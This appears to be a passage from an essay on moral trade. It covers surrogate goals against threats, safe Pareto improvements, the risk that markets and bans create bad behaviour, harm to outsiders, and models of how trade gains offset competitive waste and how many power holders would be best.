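At the last step, nothing in the model's input shows that the real threat is harmless. This method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models. But the agents could only give in or refuse, and the experiments did not test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless target.

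That choice may depend on things only the threatener knows. Suppose mistreating animals would take Alice anywhere from 3 to 7 units of resources, with every amount equally likely, and making the sphere would take 5. She will threaten whichever takes fewer units to carry out, so the sphere draws away only half of her threats. Bob could choose a surrogate that takes her 3 units, which would draw away nearly all of them. But a threat that takes 3 units to carry out is worth making if he pays just one time in eleven, compared with one in seven for a threat that takes 5, so he should expect more threats. Baumann describes this trade-off and a second one in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People judge what others care about largely by what they do, so a party has to waste resources on preventing spheres to seem to care about them. AI systems whose goals anyone could inspect would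 avoid the second problem.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that makes them all better off however they would have bargained without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates another kind with a game in which two players each choose whether to insist or yield. If both insist, each loses 9. If only one insists, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 3. Before playing, they sign a contract that turns every payoff *v* into *v*/2 + 2.5. If both insist, each now loses only 2. If only one insists, that player still gets 5, but the other gets 3. If both yield, each gets 4.

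The extra value comes from a fourth option that yields 8 units in total but gives the second player nothing, so she would never choose it without a contract to share the proceeds. The formula treats every payoff alike, so each player has the same reasons to insist or yield as before. They can therefore sign the contract without agreeing on who would have won.

They may still disagree about which contract to sign. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing side payments makes safe improvements available in many more games, but tends to make it harder to agree on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that parties who expect a failed negotiation to do little harm will demand more to begin with, just as people with insurance take more risks. It also warns that AI systems or their developers might make commitments that rule out such contracts before anyone has considered them.

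### Bad behaviour for sale, and bans

A market for moral trade might create some of the behaviour that it pays people to give up. Someone who eats meat only so that he can sell a promise to stop is making an implicit threat, because he meets both of Nozick's conditions.

Ord accepts that this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts that it would make things worse overall. He argues that people would stop offering to pay if they strongly believed that their offers were doing more harm than good.

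That reply works for a single buyer, but a thousand buyers might not stop. Suppose that a market leads 1,500 people to take up eating meat, and 1,000 vegetarians each pay one person to give it up. There are now 500 more meat-eaters than there would be without the market. But if one vegetarian stops paying, one more person eats meat and nobody else is discouraged from taking it up. Each vegetarian may therefore sensibly keep paying, even if they would all do better to stop together. Buyers could limit the damage by paying only people who had eaten meat for years before the market opened, but this would work less well for behaviour that nobody had thought of before.

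Voting can also destroy value even when no one makes a threat. Forethought notes that a majority might ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 unit from a ban and 40 would each lose 10. The majority would gain 60 units in total, while the minority would lose 400.

Through moral trade, the minority could offer the majority something worth more than 60 units to leave the activity alone, and both groups would gain. But once the majority learned it could sell exemptions, it would have a reason to propose bans it did not want. A constitution could stop majorities from banning some activities, but some of those activities might really be harmful.

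### Better by whose values?

A deal made without threats can still make the world worse, because it only has to be an improvement by the values of the people who make it. Suppose two power holders each have 100 units of resources. They pool their resources to build a hybrid society worth 160 units to each of them, a gain multiplier of 1.6. A third person, who owns nothing, would have valued their two separate societies at 20 units each but values the hybrid at −10, slightly worse than nothing. By her values, the trade has reduced the world's value from 40 units to −10.

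Ord is optimistic about outsiders because many moral trades also please people who had no part in them. Victoria and Paul's deal, for example, would please other vegetarians and other people who care about the poor. If people of all views trade often, he thinks it very unlikely that the harm to outsiders will exceed the benefits.

His condition matters because an outsider with resources can pay to change or prevent a deal she dislikes, but the third person in the example has nothing to offer. Some of those with the most at stake may never be able to bargain. Forethought points out that many groups that suffered injustice in the past won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. The roughly 200 million chickens that people kill each day can do none of these things. Developers might build digital minds that willingly serve others and never complain, even if their servitude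 were bad. People who might have had happy lives but will never exist cannot object either.

Beings that cannot bargain for themselves depend on others to do it for them. Tomasik's reformers, for example, could pay everyone else to stop running programs that suffer. But the programs' protection would depend on the reformers' wealth, and programs that nobody cared about would get none. An advocate's concern for these beings can also put them in danger. Alice has no interest in animals and would have left them alone if Bob had not cared about them.

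If moral realism is true, meaning that some moral views are correct whatever anyone thinks, everyone who trades could also be morally mistaken, and a trade could be better by all their values but worse by the correct ones. Ord considers this unlikely to happen often. He expects people's moral views to cluster around the truth even if nobody has it exactly right, so changes that look better by many of those views will usually be better. He adds that if people's views pointed systematically away from the truth, moral education and strength of will would also make things worse, so it would be odd to blame trade.

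Trade is hardly to blame if people have mistaken values, but it could make their mistakes more damaging. Two parties who each wanted to build something terrible could build 1.6 times as much of it with a good hybrid. Ord's argument is also more convincing for choices like today's than for choices about galaxies. Forethought notes that people who set off in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. It also suspects that if there is a correct moral view, most people would find it strange, and might not act on it even if they knew what it was.

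Ord's optimism and Forethought's doubts are compatible. Ord argues only that trade will tend to improve the world as judged by the correct moral view, whereas Forethought asks whether the world will come close to the best it could be. If the parties' separate projects would achieve 1 percent of the best possible value by that view, and trade doubles this to 2 percent, trade has done good but 98 percent of the possible value is still missing. How much good trade does depends on whether anyone who holds the correct view has resources to bargain with. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as in the whole population, but not all of these altruists will hold the correct view.

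If moral realism is false, there is no correct moral view by which to judge a trade. Each person can still ask whether a deal is better by her own values, including those she would hold after careful reflection. The parties may later regret a deal they were glad to make.

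## How large a loss could the gains cover?

Suppose competition destroys a fraction *d* of everyone's resources, and trade then multiplies the value of what remains by *G*. A party with linear values that would have had 1 unit of value with neither waste nor trade now has (1 − *d*)*G*. Trade covers the loss if

(1 − *d*)*G* ≥ 1, or *G* ≥ 1/(1 − *d*).

This is simple arithmetic, not a published result. The multiplier it requires rises slowly at first and then very fast.

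| Share of resources destroyed | Linear values | Value grows with the square root of resources | Satiable values, starting with ten times what the party needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 10 |

*Gain multiplier needed to cover the loss.*

A party with square-root values needs smaller gains to cover its losses, because the resources it loses first are the ones it values least. A satiable party may need no gains at all. Suppose it needs one galaxy and owns a thousandth of the 20 billion within reach. A race that burned 99.99 percent of every party's galaxies would still leave it with 2,000. It would be worse off only if the waste left it with less than it needs or destroyed the particular place it cares about.

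Most of the two-party deals described earlier would cover moderate losses. The swap of planets for stars has a multiplier of 1.5, so it would make up for losing a third of all resources. A hybrid society that is 80 percent ideal for each of two equal parties has a multiplier of 1.6 and would make up for losing 37.5 percent.

A deal can change how people spend almost all their wealth and still cover only a moderate loss. In Forethought's model of 10 billion people with $10,000 each, coordination moves 99 percent of the world's wealth into consensium and raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. If waste first cut each person's wealth to *W*, her utility with coordination would be 10 + 0.05(*W* − 100). This equals the original 260 when *W* is $5,100, so the deal would cover a loss of up to 49 percent of her wealth.

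### The most that trade can add

Suppose a party with linear values holds a share *s* of all resources, and what the others would do with theirs by default is worthless to it but not harmful. Without trade, the party gets a fraction *s* of the value it would get if all resources went to its ideal use. Trade can't give it more than all of that value, so its gain multiplier can't exceed 1/*s*.

If competition destroys a fraction *d* of the total, the most the party can get is 1 − *d* of its original maximum. This is less than the *s* it would have had with neither waste nor trade whenever

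*d* > 1 − *s*.

So no trade can cover a loss greater than 1 − *s*. This holds no matter whose resources the competition destroys, because the calculation already assumes that everything left goes to the party's ideal use. The same limit applies to parties with diminishing returns, as long as they always want more.

| Party | Upper limit on its multiplier | Largest loss that trade could cover |
|---|---|---|
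| One of two equal holders | 2 | 50% |
| Holder of 90 percent | 1.11 | 10% |
| Holder of the other 10 percent | 10 | 90% |
| One of a million equal holders | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

Two equal holders can reach their limit only with a perfect hybrid. If a race destroys more than half of their resources, no trade between them can return both to where they started.

When power is unequal, trade after a war can compensate one side for its losses but not the other. Suppose one party holds 90 percent of all resources and the other holds 10 percent. They fight, destroying a fifth of the total, and then put the rest into a perfect hybrid. Each gets 80 percent of its maximum. That is eight times what the smaller party would have had in peace without trade, but the larger party has fallen from 90 percent to 80. A dominant power can therefore expect little from compensation and should focus on preventing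 the waste.

A million equal holders have far more room, though they are unlikely to get near their limit. The thousandfold gain from funding consensium would cover a loss of up to 99.9 percent. Smaller groups have less slack. If *N* equal owners value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their private good, covering a loss of *d* requires

*N* ≥ 1/[*m*(1 − *d*)].

If *m* is one thousandth, 1,000 owners are enough to make the deal worth considering, but 10,000 are needed to make up for losing 90 percent of the galaxies.

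All this depends on the assumption that other people's default spending is worthless to the party. If it values a unit in other hands at a fraction *v* of a unit put to its own ideal use, it starts from *s* + *v*(1 − *s*), and the largest loss that trade can cover is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *v*).

If two equal holders each see a fifth of the ideal value in the other's project, trade could cover a loss of at most 40 percent of all resources, instead of 50. If the other's project does harm, *v* is negative and trade could cover a larger loss. With *v* at minus one half, each party starts at only 25 percent of its maximum, and an agreement that ended the harm could make up for the loss of three quarters of all resources. Executed threats would reduce the loss that trade could cover, because some of the remaining resources would be used to do harm.

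### Compared with what?

So far the baseline has been a world with the same division of power but without the waste or the trade. Someone deciding whether to welcome a world of many power holders might instead compare it with a world under one ruler, and the result would then depend on whose values the ruler has.

Suppose first that the ruler's values are drawn at random from those of the power holders, in proportion to their power. A linear party with a tenth of the power then has a one-in-ten chance of getting everything, which it values as much as a guaranteed tenth. The table compares what the party gets if competition destroys a fifth of all resources and trade follows with what it gets under both baselines and under a ruler who shares its values.

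| Party, with linear values | After waste and trade | Same division, no waste or trade | Random ruler, on average | Ruler with the party's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equal holders, with an 80 percent hybrid | 64% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Holder of 90 percent, with a perfect hybrid | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| One of a million holders, with consensium | 0.08% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 100% |

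*Share of the party's maximum.*

For linear values, then, trade beats a random ruler exactly when it beats the same division of power. This comparison favors the ruler, because it assumes that the struggle for power wasted nothing and that people who seize power have values no worse than anyone else's. A random ruler is a worse prospect for satiable values. A party that could get everything it wants from half of the resources is fully satisfied by an equal division, but has only an even chance of being satisfied under a random ruler.

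A party can never do better through trade than under a ruler who shares its values. That ruler would put every resource to what the party considers its best use, while even the best deal could do so only with the resources left after competition. The difference may not matter to a satiable party, but it will matter to a linear one, even if its gain multiplier is enormous. The million owners each do 800 times better than they would have done without waste or trade, but each still gets less than a thousandth of what she would get by ruling alone.

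That makes ruling look very attractive, and Forethought's 2025 essay considers whether people should therefore seek personal power. Its example is someone who has a billionth of all power but can expect a hundred-millionth of the value she would get by ruling alone. The second fraction is ten times larger because she might influence major decisions and make moral trades. If she spent her life seeking power and increased hers a hundredfold, she could expect a millionth of that value.

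If people, and perhaps AIs and aliens, would mostly converge on the same values after careful reflection, she would do better to work on humanity's survival. Suppose the future is worth 10 percent of the best possible one if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would also add a millionth of the best possible value, and Forethought thinks a life's work could do more than that. But if there would be no convergence at all, the essay grants that she has an argument for seeking power. If many people acted on that argument, they would create the competition that causes the losses trade is supposed to cover.

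A ruler who shares someone's values today might also fail to reach the values both would endorse after reflection. Forethought worries that a dictator would be surrounded by people who depended on the dictator's favour and would flatter rather than argue. Equals who disagree might do better, provided they talked to one another rather than retreating into their own circles of friends and agreeable AI systems.

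MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, give a rough idea of how far the future may fall short of what the ideal ruler would achieve. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 percent of the best possible value. In his earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put the figure below 1 percent. He now thinks that trade, combined with some people arriving at the right values, is enough to raise it comfortably above 1 percent, leaving aside the risk of futures with vast suffering.

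### How many power holders would be best?

A random ruler is the extreme case of a small group in power. Forethought warned in a 2025 essay that a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. OscarD, commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, pointed out that a small random group is also more likely to include an unusually high proportion of such people. Shrinking a randomly chosen group makes the share of power they hold more variable but doesn't change its average.

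The variability is harmful only if the first bit of power in good hands does more good than the next. If 10 percent of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as 1 percent, a certain 1 percent is better than a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument they had meant to make. Trade is the reason to expect the first bit to do more, since a few people with the right values can buy whatever others barely want.

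Forethought's model of moral diversity, from April 2026, puts numbers on this. It assumes that the correct values are linear, and it begins with three types of people:

- *Altruists*, whom the essay calls bodhisattvas, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds.
- *Rivals* also have linear wants, but these are not resource-compatible with the altruists'. They may want space to stay empty, for example, or want to fill it with copies of themselves.
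- *Easygoers* care about the Milky Way and hardly at all about distant galaxies.

An auction then distributes the resources of space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby resources, and the altruists and rivals buy the rest cheaply. If there are *B* altruists and *R* rivals, and the two groups have equal average wealth, the future has *B*/(*R* + *B*) of its possible value.

If a fraction *p* of people are altruists and a fraction *q* are rivals, a large random group of power holders achieves *p*/(*p* + *q*) on average. A small group may contain neither type, in which case the distant galaxies go to no good use. For *N* power holders, the average is

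[*p*/(*p* + *q*)] × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*],

where the second bracket is the chance of having at least one altruist or rival.

In Forethought's example, one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival. If the altruists started with a ten-thousandth of the resources, they would finish with half, a gain multiplier of 5,000. By the break-even condition, a gain that large would cover a loss of 99.98 percent. The multiplier is large because nearly everyone else is an easygoer with little use for most of what is for sale.

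If there were no auction and everyone kept an equal share of every galaxy, the altruists would get one part in 10,000 on average, whether there were ten power holders or ten million. In this model, all the benefit of a larger group comes from trade, as OscarD's argument implies.

### Adding the destroyers

The fourth type is the destroyer, who can ruin the future for everyone. Some might value expansion for its own sake and start a race that wasted most of space. Others might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would wipe out everything it reached, or threaten to do so and then have to follow through. In the model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. If a fraction *r* of people are destroyers, the average becomes

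[*p*/(*p* + *q*)] × [(1 − *r*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q* − *r*)^*N*].

| Power holders | No destroyers | One person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

*Average share of possible value, with one altruist and one rival per 10,000 people.*

At first, each new power holder might be the group's first altruist, and a destroyer would have little to destroy. Once the group probably includes an altruist, each newcomer mainly adds the risk of a destroyer. With these figures, the best number of power holders is about 15,000.

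Forethought does not know the true rates, so it averages over wide ranges of guesses. It finds that without destroyers, each tenfold increase in the number of power holders helps about equally until there are 100,000 to a million of them, after which further increases add little. With destroyers, the best number is about 10,000.

Two other benefits favour a fairly large group. One is that more people can fund moral public goods. Forethought guesses that *m*, the value of the shared good relative to a private one, could lie between a millionth and 1, with each factor of ten equally likely. A group of *N* can gain from a deal only if *Nm* is at least 1, so the chance that a deal is worthwhile is log₁₀(*N*)/6. This is 50 percent for a thousand people, 67 percent for 10,000 and 100 percent for a million.

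The other benefit is better reflection. Forethought expects that going from one power holder to between 10 and 100 would be enough to expose each of them to real disagreement. A group of up to about 10,000 might also include a champion of a rare moral view with an insight the others had missed. Beyond that size, more champions would add little, because the group would probably include someone willing to have AI systems search every known moral view for such insights.

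Overall, Forethought estimates that the best number of power holders is about 10⁴ to 10⁶, if they differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do. It gives less weight to destroyers than to the benefits, because it doubts that one person could do so much damage. The other power holders could foresee the danger and refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without verifiable commitments.

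### How far to trust the estimate

The share of people who are altruists is the least certain input. Forethought multiplies three guesses: 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 percent of those would start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from one person in a million to one in four.

The best number of power holders varies greatly within that range. If destroyers stay at one in 100,000, the formula above gives an optimum of about 45 power holders when altruists and rivals each make up a tenth of the population, and about 90,000 when each makes up a millionth. In the second case, even with that many power holders, the future has only 3 percent of its possible value on average.

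The rate of destroyers changes the best number much less than the rate of altruists does. Forethought's guesses for the rate of destroyers range from one person in 10,000 to one in 100 million. With altruists and rivals back at one in 10,000 each, the best number rises from about 5,500 to 50,000 as destroyers become rarer over that range, and the average value at the best number rises from 19 percent to nearly 50 percent.

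Rivals may also be much more common than altruists. If one person in 100 is a rival and one in 10,000 is an altruist, the future reaches less than 1 percent of its possible value no matter how many people share power, and increasing their number beyond a few hundred hardly helps. Forethought accepts that a few altruists achieve little when more than a tenth of people are rivals, and in that case it relies on moral public goods instead.

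The model treats waste crudely. A destroyer ruins everything, and without one competition causes no loss, so the model leaves out ordinary arming and fighting. A space race might also be less destructive than the model assumes. Sandberg observed that sending probes to every reachable galaxy would require only a small fraction of one solar system. If a destroyer's race wasted half of all resources rather than all of them, 100,000 power holders would achieve 34 percent of the possible value on average, instead of 18 percent.

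Moorhouse raised a different problem in reply to OscarD. Views that give less and less weight to each extra good thing are usually more sensitive to bad things, and there may be particular ways to produce a lot of what such a view considers bad. More actors could then produce more of the bad as well as the good. He also suggested, though he hadn't worked it out, that people with linear values might get a smaller multiplier from trade when they have few trading partners. The 1/*s* limit supports this, since dividing power among more people lowers each person's share and so raises the ceiling on the multiplier. But a higher multiplier on a smaller share doesn't necessarily leave anyone with more.

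Power holders may also be much more alike than random strangers. If a thousand employees of one AI company seized power together, they might be hardly more varied than a handful of people chosen at random. Forethought considers this a major limitation of the model, especially for small groups. It also suspects that the true optimum is above its range, partly because concentrated power is unfair and tends to go to the wrong people, and partly because the correct values may not be linear. Its main practical conclusion is that preventing a coup by a small group matters more than preventing power from concentrating among a broad class of wealthy people.

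### Adding up gains across moral views

Multipliers in the thousands are hard to reconcile with Ord's doubt that moral trade could ever do as much good as ordinary trade. Ordinary trade lets people specialise, and without it they might do little more than survive. He suspects that having one kind of trade already provides the main gains, and he expects moral trade to be limited because it is hard to know what people would have done anyway. He still thinks the gains could be large, since charities with opposing aims alone spend billions of dollars a year.

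They disagree partly because they have different worlds in mind. Ord is thinking of donors and diets, in a society where ordinary trade already works well. The largest multipliers come from hypothetical cases in which most people have no strong use for distant galaxies, or in which a million owners keep a promise to fund the same thing. Deals between two equal parties with linear values can at most double their value, which fits Ord's more modest expectations.

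What would count as the total gain from moral trade is also unclear. Economists can add up the gains from ordinary trade because those gains are largely of one kind, improvements in people's wellbeing. Gains from moral trade are improvements by the standards of different moral views. Ord says there would be a clear answer of a kind if trade made the world 10 percent better by every view's standards. If the figure differed between views, someone would have to decide whether to weight the views by popularity or by how likely they are to be true.

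Even with agreed weights, the total would depend on how the views' units compare. Suppose trade raises the world's value from 100 to 110 by one view and from 10 to 15 by another. If the units are equal, the total rises from 110 to 125, or 14 percent. If one unit of the second view is worth 100 of the first, the total rises from 1,100 to 1,610, or 46 percent. Philosophers have no accepted way to compare the units, and many moral theories don't allow value to be expressed in such numbers at all.

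The multiplier for a single view also depends on what that view counts as zero. If zero means unused resources, a rise from 100 to 150 is a multiplier of 1.5. If the view instead assigned zero to a world that scored 90 on that scale, the same change would be a rise from 10 to 60, a multiplier of 6.

The break-even test is more robust than the multiplier. Trade has covered a party's loss if the party ranks the final outcome at least as high as the one with neither waste nor trade. The party doesn't need to assign numbers to make this comparison unless it has to weigh uncertain outcomes. We can apply the test to each view separately, without adding the views together. This becomes a problem when the answers differ, as they do for the holders of 90 and 10 percent.

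Forethought suggests measuring gains in resources instead. Each party's gain is the extra resources it would have needed to do as well without trade, and the total gain is the sum of these amounts. If two parties with 100 units each build a hybrid that multiplies their value by 1.6, each would have needed another 60 units, so the total gain is 120 units.

This gives a common unit, but it can produce strange totals. Each of the million owners who fund consensium would have needed another 999 galaxies to do as well alone. Together they would have needed almost a billion more galaxies, though they own only a million.

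Measuring gains in resources also gives more weight to parties that want more. Suppose a satiable party wants one galaxy, has half of one, and gets the other half through trade. A linear party that wants all 20 billion galaxies gains a billion. The linear party's gain in resources is two billion times as large, but it is only 5 percent of what that party wants, while the satiable party goes from half satisfied to fully satisfied. Forethought leaves open whether the vast ideal of an unlimited view should count for more than the modest ideal of a satiable one.
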